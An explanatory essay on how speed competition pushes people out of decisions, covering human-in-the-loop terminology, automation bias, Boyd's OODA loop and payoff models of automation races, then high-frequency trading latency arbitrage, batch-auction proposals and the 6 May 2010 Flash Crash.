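# Speed Competition and the Loss of Human Judgment: Algorithmic Trading, Air Defence, Nuclear Warning and AI

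## How speed can push people out of a decision

Speed competition is rivalry in which acting first is an advantage in itself. Share traders compete this way, as do air-defence crews and their attackers. Governments that fear a nuclear strike have a related problem, since a missile in flight leaves them only minutes to respond. In all three fields, events began to move faster than people can deliberate. Some organisations responded with delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make. Others left the decision to a person who had very little time to make it. Armies and companies now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI).

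### Where the person stands

Engineers and soldiers often describe a person's role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, settles on a response and carries it out. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three positions:

- **Human in the loop:** the machine does part of the work, then stops and acts only after a person approves.
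- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

Labels such as "out of the loop" mean little unless they refer to a specific task. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a landmine and a toaster both operate with humans out of the loop once someone has activated them. A self-driving car may steer itself while its passenger still chooses the destination.

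*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, reproduces a finer, ten-step scale drawn up by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At step 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto, and at step 7 it acts first and informs the operator afterwards. The single step from 5 to 6 means that an operator who does nothing allows the action instead of blocking it.

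In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should drop this vocabulary. One objection is that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on how one defines the task. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The more serious objection is that the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on counts as "in the loop" just as much as someone who understands the situation and might refuse. The terms are still useful for sorting systems, but only if one states the task and the time alongside them.

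Officials give speed as one reason for moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, who told a Senate committee in February 2020 that the military had to make this change so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance".

### What happens to the person who stays

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they adopt a wrong answer because the system offered it.

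In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate in view. The experts worked against a time limit for half of each round. The AI improved their results overall, but it also led them to abandon correct estimates for wrong ones. These errors of commission occurred at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies.

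Under time pressure, the experts did not give up correct answers more often, but they relied on the AI more and made larger errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite one older experiment in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Their own study, with twenty-eight people doing one task on a website, is too small to settle whether time pressure makes people rely on AI more. It does show that experts can defer to AI even when they have time to spare.

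Watching a machine also makes people worse at taking over from it. Hawley and colleagues review evidence that even motivated operators struggle to keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Operators who no longer run a process themselves also notice trouble later, take longer to step in, and lose their skills. The more reliable the automation, the greater the harm when it fails. Delegation therefore increases the time a person needs in a crisis, which is a problem if the task was delegated because time was short.

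### Boyd's cycle and the claim that the faster side wins

John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist of strategy, gave the best-known account of why speed wins. He described conflict as a contest in which each side repeats a cycle of four steps: observe what is happening, orient (make sense of it), decide, and act. Soldiers call this cycle the "OODA loop", after the initials of the steps.

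In his briefing slides, which appear in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd advises operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's cycle. The aim is to compress one's own time and stretch out the adversary's. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, quotes the message of Boyd's 1976 briefing on air combat: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." A pilot who changes direction before his opponent has finished responding to the last change leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. The opponent becomes confused and overreacts or underreacts.

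Boyd's own claim was subtler than "the faster side wins." *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on his ideas, describes an invented contest in which the side with the inherently slower cycle holds the initiative because it reads its opponent better. According to *Influence strategies*, Boyd had used the phrase "OODA loop" for some two decades before he first defined it on paper in January 1996. His evidence was historical examples that he picked himself, such as the German invasion of France in 1940 and American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s over Korea. Even his own tally of fast armoured offensives, which Richards reprints, includes five failures and twelve successes. A list like that can illustrate a theory, but it doesn't show how often speed decided the outcome.

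Boyd looked to people rather than machines for speed. The introduction to Air University's edition quotes him as saying, "Machines do not fight wars. People fight wars," and it stresses trained subordinates whom commanders trust to act on their own.

Even a commander who only suspects that a rival can finish the cycle sooner has a reason to shorten his own. Sensors and weapons may already be about as fast as engineers can make them, so the slow steps that remain are orientation and decision, which people carry out.

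### The time budget

How much room a person has comes down to a subtraction:

**time for judgment = decision window − detection time − time to carry out the response**

The decision window runs from the moment a sensor first registers an event to the last moment at which a response still works. Detection time is the time the equipment then needs to turn that first signal into something a person can read and act on. The response also takes time, because a launcher has to turn and an interceptor has to fly.

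Take a ship under missile attack, with invented round numbers.

| | Decision window | Detection | Response | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 60 s | 20 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| Faster missile | 50 s | 20 s | 25 s | 5 s |
| Faster still | 45 s | 20 s | 25 s | 0 s |

Between the top two rows, the window shrinks by a sixth, but the time for judgment shrinks by two-thirds because detection and response take as long as before. An operator with fifteen seconds to judge might radio a neighbouring ship to ask whether the contact is a friendly aircraft, but five seconds is only enough to read the label on the screen and press a button.

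The same rules can give the operator full authority over every launch in all three rows, but in the bottom row that authority is useless. DiNapoli cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is responsible for it and has enough time to deliberate. The operator in the bottom row meets all of these conditions except having enough time.

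When an operator has almost no time for judgment, the system's default decides the outcome. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan distinguish management by consent, in which the operator must approve a launch, from management by exception, in which the operator has a set period to veto one. Under consent, the system holds its fire unless the operator approves by reflex; under exception, it fires. In effect, the person who chose the setting made the decision, perhaps months earlier and without this particular aircraft in mind. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 had only a nominal veto of this kind. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons of this kind, which can fire under human supervision against attacks too fast for a human response.

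Automation can also give people back time to decide. If software cuts detection from 20 seconds to 10, the operator facing the faster missile again has 15 seconds to decide instead of 5. His commander can leave him the extra 10 seconds for judgment or use them to act sooner, but leaving them for judgment is riskier when a rival acts sooner.

### Why both sides automate when neither wants to

Suppose two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each can keep a person's approval in its system or automate. If they are equally fast they split the prize, 5 each. If only one automates, it takes 9 and leaves 1. Automating also brings a risk of accidents, which costs the side that does it 3 on average. The numbers are invented, but subtracting the 3 wherever a side automates gives this table:

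| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 6 |
| **A automates** | A 6, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 6 by automating and 5 by keeping approval too. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping approval. A does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by keeping approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. High-frequency trading, in which computers compete to react within thousandths or millionths of a second, is a real example.

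Both sides already know the true accident risk of automating, which is a loss of 3 in the table. The added speed raises each side's payoff by 4 whatever the other does (from 5 to 9, or from 1 to 5), so new information about the risk would change their choice only if it showed a loss greater than 4. Both would still automate after a warning of a smaller loss, even if it were correct, public and widely believed.

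Three things would alter the choice.

- **An enforceable common rule.** Fine anyone who automates 2. The lone automator's 6 drops to 4, which is less than the 5 it gets by holding back, and automating against an automated rival now yields 0 instead of 2, less than the 1 from holding back. The fine has to reach both sides, and somebody has to be able to detect a breach. A bare promise leaves the 6 on offer to whoever breaks it.
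- **A changed payoff.** Suppose accidents also do 2 worth of damage to bystanders, for which nobody pays. A law that makes the automating side liable raises its cost from 3 to 5, past the line at 4, and each side then holds back out of self-interest.
- **A way to make speed worthless.** If an umpire treats all moves within the same minute as simultaneous, the rivals split the prize however fast they are. Automating then yields 5 − 3 = 2, against 5 for keeping the person.

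The table describes a single round. Rivals who meet repeatedly may each hold back as long as the other does, but only if each can see what the other is doing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person approved a given action. The table also applies only when the rival is making a choice. A ship's crew cannot bargain with an incoming missile, so at that moment only the time budget applies. The table may well apply years earlier, however, to the states that design missiles and defences against them.

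### Too fast or too much

People also hand over decisions when there is more work than they can check, even if no single item is urgent. This is a problem of throughput. It differs from the problem of latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, which is the reason to delegate when a rival or a missile would act before a person could. Hawley and colleagues list similar motives for automating: some functions are beyond human limits, while others can be performed by people only poorly or with a heavy workload.

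In a simulation experiment by Cummings and colleagues, operators supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles at once, giving high-level instructions rather than steering them by hand. They performed significantly worse and had a significantly poorer grasp of the situation with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. This was true at both slow and fast tempos of operations, which suggests that having too many things to watch can by itself overwhelm people.

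Having too few reviewers and having too little time for each decision are problems with different remedies. Suppose a system produces 600 items a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, for a total of 50 hours of work. One reviewer working an eight-hour day has 48 seconds per item, which in practice means approving most of them unread. Seven reviewers could check them all, or their employer could check only a sample or produce fewer items. None of these measures helps an operator who has five seconds to make a decision, because they don't give him more time to make it. A shortage of reviewers usually results from a decision about money, even where managers attribute it to speed.

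The two problems can occur together, as when many missiles arrive at once. Firms can also end up competing on throughput, if checking everything loses them business to rivals that check less.

### Five questions for any case

1. **Who or what set the pace?** It may have been a rival who could have chosen otherwise, the physics of a missile's flight, or an employer's wish to save on staff. The payoff table fits only where rivals were choosing.
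2. **How much time was left?** This is the result of the subtraction, in seconds or minutes, set against what a person needed to do with it.
3. **What warnings existed beforehand?** If the people in charge knew of the danger and went ahead, more information would probably not have stopped them.
4. **What did people still decide?** The answer has to name the task. It should include choices made in advance, such as the default setting, as well as those made in the moment.
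5. **Could anyone stop the clock for all parties?** One side that pauses alone may simply lose. An exchange that halts trading for everybody takes nothing from any trader's position relative to the others, whereas no referee can halt a missile.

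## High-frequency trading: the race for microseconds

Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealing desks handled most trades. Some were market makers, who stood ready to buy from anyone selling and sell to anyone buying, and earned the small gap between the two prices. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over this work on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of research on trading rules. Their programs compete over microseconds, or millionths of a second. A lead this small is worth money because of how exchanges handle orders.

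### The order book

Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the book. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will take, and the spread is the gap between them. Waiting orders provide liquidity, the amount people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

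A new order that meets the price of a waiting order trades with it immediately, at the waiting order's price. If several waiting orders qualify, the one with the best price trades first, and the oldest goes first among those with equal prices. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how the exchange's computer processes messages about each share one at a time, in the order it receives them. Messages that arrive at the same instant are still processed one by one, and requests to cancel an order join the same queue. Exchanges inherited these rules from human trading, when nobody measured a lead in microseconds.

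### One race, step by step

Shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trade in New York. A futures contract on the same index trades in Chicago. The figures in the following example are invented.

A market maker's program offers to buy the fund's shares at $100.00 and sell them at $100.02, for up to 500 shares. The future in Chicago then jumps by the equivalent of five cents a share, so a share in the fund is worth about $100.06. The offer to sell at $100.02 is now stale, meaning it reflects old information. The news reaches the computers of the market maker and two rivals, A and B, at the same moment.

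| Microseconds after the news | Message reaching the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A's order to buy 500 shares at $100.02 | A gets all 500 |
| 18 | The market maker's request to cancel | Fails, too late |
| 21 | B's order to buy 500 shares at $100.02 | Fails, nothing left |

A has paid $100.02 for shares worth $100.06 and can secure the four cents by selling the future in Chicago. On 500 shares, A gains $20 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, which means profiting from a price gap so obvious that firms compete only to react first. A had no private information and no better opinion of what the shares were worth.

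Equally fast equipment would not have protected the market maker. In *Viewpoint*, a set of lecture slides, the University of Chicago economist Eric Budish (2023) calculates the probability of losing when N equally fast firms see the news and one of them has the stale quote. That firm loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or four times in five when there are five firms, because it sends one cancellation against everyone else's orders.

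Each firm therefore buys speed whatever its rivals do, so that it can trade against their outdated quotes and cancel its own before they can do the same. Aldridge presents the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the payoff table in the previous section.

### A prize that competition did not shrink

Economists usually expect easy profits to disappear once enough people chase them. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) checked whether this had happened with sniping by using exchange data precise to the millisecond to compare the S&P 500 future with a fund that tracks the same index.

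Over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices move almost in step, but at shorter intervals the correlation breaks down. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in a draft of the same paper, put the median correlation in 2011 at about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond, where 1 means that the prices move together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. This happens because each security has its own order book, so one price moves first and traders have to carry the change across to the other. For this single pair, Budish and his colleagues counted about a thousand chances a day to profit from the gap, worth some $75 million a year.

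Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. How often the opportunities arose depended mostly on how much prices were moving. A summary in the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* contrasts this with the standard theory, in which competition makes prices converge. Here, competition only raised the speed a firm needed to win. A blink takes about 400 milliseconds, so people were already too slow for this trade in 2005.

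Firms spent heavily to save a few milliseconds. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, laid in a nearly straight line at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead". Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. Light needs roughly 4 milliseconds each way, so there was little more time to save on that route.

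Firms also looked for other ways to save time. They rented space for their computers beside the exchanges' own (co-location), moved trading programs from software into hardware, and bought property next to exchanges and even on their roofs. Reports in April 2021 described dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. Budish suggests that the most important expense may be skilled people.

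### Who pays for the race

A market maker who expects to be sniped widens the spread to cover the loss. Budish's slides set out a model that isolates this effect by assuming away the other reasons for a spread, such as the risk that a customer knows something the dealer does not. In equilibrium:

**λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)**

Here s is the spread, λ_invest is how often ordinary investors arrive to trade, λ_jump is how often the public value of the security jumps, and J is the size of the jump. Investors pay half the spread on each trade, so the left side is what they pay in total. The right side is what trading firms can gain from jumps large enough to be worth sniping.

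In the race above, jumps are always 5 cents and come twice a minute, while eight investors a minute each trade one share. A half-spread of 1 cent then balances the equation, because investors pay 8 × 1 = 8 cents a minute and the jumps yield 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 cents a minute.

A second equation sets the same 8 cents equal to the number of fast firms multiplied by what each spends on speed, so investors ultimately pay for all the spending on speed. If speed costs a firm 1.6 cents a minute, the market supports five firms. If the price of the technology halves, ten firms enter and investors still pay 8 cents.

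According to the draft, sniping also makes markets thin as well as expensive. A market maker who offers ten times as many shares loses ten times as much when the quote goes stale, but only some investors want to trade that many. Market makers therefore offer fewer shares at each price, and large orders move the price more.

### Counting the races in London

Budish, Cramton and Shim had measured one trade. To measure how much of a whole market consists of such races, researchers also needed records of the losing orders. Ordinary market data omit these because an order that arrives too late does not change the order book. But the exchange does send the loser a message, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, used its legal powers to obtain these messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues analysed about 2.2 billion of them, covering the 350 largest listed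 companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same shares at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. They set the maximum gap for each race by adding 29 microseconds, the shortest time in which they saw any firm react to an answer from the exchange, to the time the exchange needed to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

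| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Time that races take up in the average FTSE 100 share | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Value of the average race | about £2 |

The FTSE 100 is the index of the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and more than 80% of losses. Snipers won about nine races in ten, and in the rest the firm that had posted the quote cancelled it in time. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because a later one went through a slightly faster entry computer.

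Latency arbitrage costs an individual investor very little. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about half a basis point (0.005%) of the value traded, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. It is larger relative to the average spread of just over 3 basis points, and they calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They put the total at about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

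The worldwide figure is the weakest of these because it is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the definition of a race. It also excludes futures, currencies and government bonds, where firms race too. Critics and defenders of high-frequency trading can both find support in the results. Michael Lewis, in his book *Flash Boys*, called the market "rigged", while the industry lobbyist Bill Harts called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues think that households saving for retirement need not worry about the cost, but that it matters to large investors.

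### What automation improved

The same shift to computers made trading cheaper. Aldridge cites 2011 research by Hendershott and colleagues, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Programs can update thousands of quotes without a room full of dealers, so market makers can afford to earn less on each trade.

Fast traders also help prices reflect news, according to studies reviewed in *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021). Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. Carrion found that prices reflected market-wide news more quickly on days when these traders were more active. The paper also mentions a theoretical benefit: fast traders are more willing to hold shares from the time one investor sells until another wants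 to buy.

Budish, Cramton and Shim do not dispute that trading costs fell. They argue that spreads are wider than they need to be, even if they are narrower than under human dealers. The timing of the fall in costs gives their argument some support. Aquilina and colleagues point to studies that place most of it between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms raced over microseconds. This suggests that most of the benefit came from replacing people with computers, and little from making those computers a few microseconds faster. Dates alone cannot prove this, because costs that have already fallen a long way have less room to fall. Fast trading has also been blamed for instability, above all for its part in the crash of 6 May 2010.

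### What people still decide

Firms win these races by 5 to 10 microseconds, which leaves no time for human judgment, so people are out of the loop for each order. They decide beforehand which signals a program reacts to, how many shares it offers, how wide a spread it charges and how large a loss it may run up before it stops. Over a trading day, a person can be on the loop, watching the totals and able to switch the program off, but by the time they do, it may have sent many thousands of orders.

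The race also puts pressure on the work that people do in advance. Budish, Cramton and Shim observe in their draft that error checking takes time, which gives firms an incentive to sacrifice robust code for speed. If a firm's program spent 10 microseconds checking that an order was not absurdly large, that check alone would lose it many of the races in London. Exchanges can relieve some of the pressure by checking everybody's orders themselves, as the London exchange's entry computers do, because no firm loses its place when the same check applies equally to all.

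High-frequency trading firms automated the work of keeping quotes up to date, where a slow response costs money. Fund managers can still judge whether a company is worth its share price. That takes hours or weeks, but an investor who plans to hold shares for ten years loses very little by waiting another day to decide. As Budish points out, companies publish their earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, or once a quarter, and a lead of three milliseconds has nothing to do with how well a business is run.

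### Taking away the reward for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treat them all as simultaneous. It would then add up what buyers want and what sellers offer at each price, find the price at which the two meet, and carry out every trade at that price. Unfilled orders would carry over to the next auction.

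Budish (2015), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, describes three things that could happen in an interval. Usually no one trades and the orders carry over. Sometimes one investor wants a few shares and buys them at the lowest price on offer, much as they would now. The outcome differs from today's only when public news sets off a burst of orders.

In the race above, the market maker's cancellation arrived 6 microseconds too late. In a batch auction it would almost always arrive in time, because the market maker has until the end of the interval. If the news broke just before the end and the cancellation arrived too late, A and B would both be bidding for 500 shares they know are worth $100.06. If A bids only $100.02, B can bid $100.03 and get them, so the two push the price up towards $100.06. The market maker then sells at close to the right price, and the sniper's profit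 disappears.

A speed advantage still helps in the rare case where one firm gets its order in before the interval closes and another just misses. According to the draft, when auctions are held at intervals of τ, a lead of δ is worth δ/τ of its value in continuous trading. With auctions once a second, a lead of one millisecond would keep a thousandth of its value, which would hardly justify spending $300 million on a cable.

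A speed bump, or deliberate delay, is a smaller change. IEX, a US exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. Because the delay applies equally to cancellations and snipers' orders, it does not help a market maker cancel an outdated quote in time. It does protect orders that instruct the exchange to keep their price in line with the wider market, because the exchange can reprice them while the snipers' orders are still waiting. Another design delays only orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers time to cancel. But it also delays ordinary investors' orders, and the quotes they were trying to trade against may be gone when they arrive.

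Budish rejects several cruder measures. Requiring quotes to stay in the book for a minimum time would make sniping worse, because market makers could not withdraw stale quotes. A tax on cancellations would penalise market makers for keeping prices current. A tax on all trades would discourage sniping only if it were large, and investors would end up paying it.

### Where exchanges have tried it

Cboe Europe, Deutsche Börse and other European exchanges have run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading for years. The auctions grew after EU rules capped trading on dark pools, which are private venues that do not display orders. Aldridge reports a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which found that 99.9% of the orders sent to these auctions took their price from elsewhere, mostly from the continuous market. The auctions have therefore not properly tested the proposal,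 because an auction that copies its price from a continuous order book cannot show whether a market could work without one.

Taiwan's stock exchange offers a better test because it ran its main market by auction. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang, as summarised by Aldridge, found that market quality improved overall, with mixed effects on how accurately prices reflected information. In 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. Lee and colleagues found that liquidity and price efficiency then improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, with only a marginal effect on efficiency for large ones. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more.

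Aldridge concludes that batching delays price discovery, the process by which trades reveal what a security is worth. No trade can happen between auctions, so news that arrives just after one can't affect the trading price until the next. In her model, batch auctions leave traders worse off than an ordinary exchange, partly because even the most urgent trader waits half an interval on average.

The drawbacks of batch auctions depend on the interval between them. Taiwan's auctions were 5 seconds apart after 2014, fifty times the tenth of a second in the 2015 proposal. With the shorter interval, the average wait would be 50 milliseconds, an eighth of a blink. The Taiwanese results are therefore strong evidence against slow auctions but weaker evidence against fast ones. Aldridge herself says that short intervals keep prices current but restore part of the race. She also accepts that batching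 may suit the open and close of trading, or thinly traded shares.

Exchanges have little reason to run the missing experiment. They sell co-location and fast data feeds, and trading firms would pay less for these if there were less to gain from being first. Aquilina and colleagues similarly argue that the firms that profit from the race have a strong incentive to preserve the present rules.

Budish identifies two more obstacles. Traders want to be where other traders already are, so an exchange that changes its rules before others do risks attracting too few traders. Regulators could change the rules for every exchange, but they reasonably ask for proof that the new design works, and someone has to try it first. In 2015 he suggested a pilot in part of the market for US government bonds. IEX, the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange all proposed speed bumps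 between 2015 and 2019, and regulators had to rule on some of them case by case, without a broad consensus on what the rules should be. In 2023 Budish still described the continuous order book as the most widely used design in the world.

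## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within a few minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated it jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs released a final report that September, the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The trade publication FOW summarised it at length in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

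Markets were already nervous. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that investors were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming jobs report. The SEC (2010) gave early figures for how far prices stood below the previous day's close:

| New York time | S&P 500 future | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.8% | −1.5% |
| 2:40 p.m. | −4.4% | −3.9% |
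| Low, between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m. | −9.2% | −9.2% |
| 3:00 p.m. | −5.1% | −5.0% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | −3.5% | −3.3% |

The crash began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract traded in Chicago. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. As the news worsened, investors held back, and the value of E-mini buy orders waiting to be filled fell from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon.

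### The sale of 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but FOW noted that press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial.

The company used a program that automatically sent sell orders to the exchange, targeting 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. The program had no minimum price and no minimum time for completing the sale. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists three alternatives: selling the contracts as one block, handing the order to a broker, or having the company manage the sale itself. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a trade at least as large, but had spread it over five hours and carried out part of it by hand.

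No rival forced these settings on the company. It may have wanted protection quickly on a bad day, but it was not competing to react first, so a price limit would not have made it lose to a faster trader. Twenty minutes was also long enough for a person to cancel or slow the order, but the program ran until 2:51, more than five minutes after prices began to rise.

The first buyers included high-frequency trading firms, other middlemen, and investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought futures in Chicago and sold shares or index funds in New York, which spread the selling to the stock market.

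The high-frequency firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. By 2:41 they had built up about 3,300. Over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund's program for buyers. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts while doing so, a third of all volume. The price of the future fell by about 3%.

Few other buyers were left by then, so the fast traders bought from and sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7% over roughly the same 15 seconds. Only $58 million of buy orders remained in the order book, less than 1% of the morning's total.

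### How the selling fed itself

The program used trading volume as its guide to how much it could safely sell. That usually works, because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers. But volume counts every trade, including those between traders who do not want to keep what they buy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that long-term investors want to buy 5,000 contracts a minute. If total volume is 50,000, the program sells 4,500 in the following minute, and the investors can take them all. Suppose fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 150,000. The program now sells 13,500, but the investors still want only 5,000. The other 8,500 go to fast traders who already hold nearly as many as they are willing to. They resell at once, volume rises again, and the program sells still more.

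Volume actually rose more than in this example. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that the E-mini's volume per minute was nearly eight times as high during the 36 minutes of crash and recovery as earlier in the day. At the earlier volume, a program set to 9% would have needed roughly two and a half hours to sell 75,000 contracts. The setting produced the faster pace without anyone at the fund having to choose it.

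The fast traders accounted for a third of the volume between 2:41 and 2:44, so their trading was responsible for roughly a third of the program's selling pace in those minutes. The rest came from everyone else rushing to trade. A minimum price would have broken the loop whatever the source of the volume, because the program would have stopped selling once the market fell below it.

### Five seconds in Chicago

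Many investors protect themselves with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker or exchange to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. In a falling market, one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The Chicago exchange had software called stop logic to prevent these chain reactions. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the software checks after a trade whether the new price would set off a series of stop-loss orders that would carry the E-mini outside a permitted range of 6 index points, a little over half a percent, in either direction. If so, it pauses trading before those orders can execute.

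At 2:45:28 p.m. the software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb. Kirilenko and his colleagues measured a rise of 6.4% over the 23 minutes after the low.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the five-second pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. This is plausible, since five seconds is ample time for trading programs to recalculate their prices. New buy orders can also collect in the book while matching is suspended, without sellers immediately using them up. The pause mainly helped automated traders, because a person could hardly have done more in five seconds than notice that trading had stopped.

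The fund was still selling as the price recovered, so an end to its selling cannot explain the recovery. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after it, so it was selling more than twice as fast while the price was rising. Enough buyers had returned to absorb all of these sales.

It is harder to establish whether the pause brought them back. The software acts only after a sudden fall, when bargain hunters may be about to step in anyway, so prices would often rebound even if the pause did nothing. The software had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008, but a fair test would compare such pauses with equally steep falls that just missed triggering one. The events of 6 May are consistent with the pause having worked, but they also show that a five-second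 pause in one market was not enough to protect the others.

### When the people had to decide

The second phase took place in individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Many of these kept falling after the price of the futures contract had begun to rise.

Some trading firms had set their own systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. According to FOW's summary of the regulators' account, the people deciding asked whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much they had already lost, whether they were near their risk limits, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it.

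The program had stopped buying in an instant, but its owner needed minutes to answer these sensible questions and judge whether it was safe to resume. Some firms returned but quoted wider spreads or offered to trade fewer shares, while others stayed out. A few traded manually, but their staff could cover only a handful of securities.

When a firm pauses trading on its own, it withdraws its buy orders while everyone else's sell orders stay in the market. This is prudent for the firm, but when many firms do it at once, there is nobody left to sell to. The Chicago pause avoided this by stopping buyers and sellers together.

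Dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves then sent many of those orders to the exchanges, adding to the selling there when few buyers were left. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, and many of these became market orders, which are filled at whatever price is available.

Exchange rules required market makers to quote prices continuously. Some met the requirement with stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the genuine buyers had withdrawn, one cent was the highest remaining bid for some securities, and the exchanges' computers carried out trades at that price.

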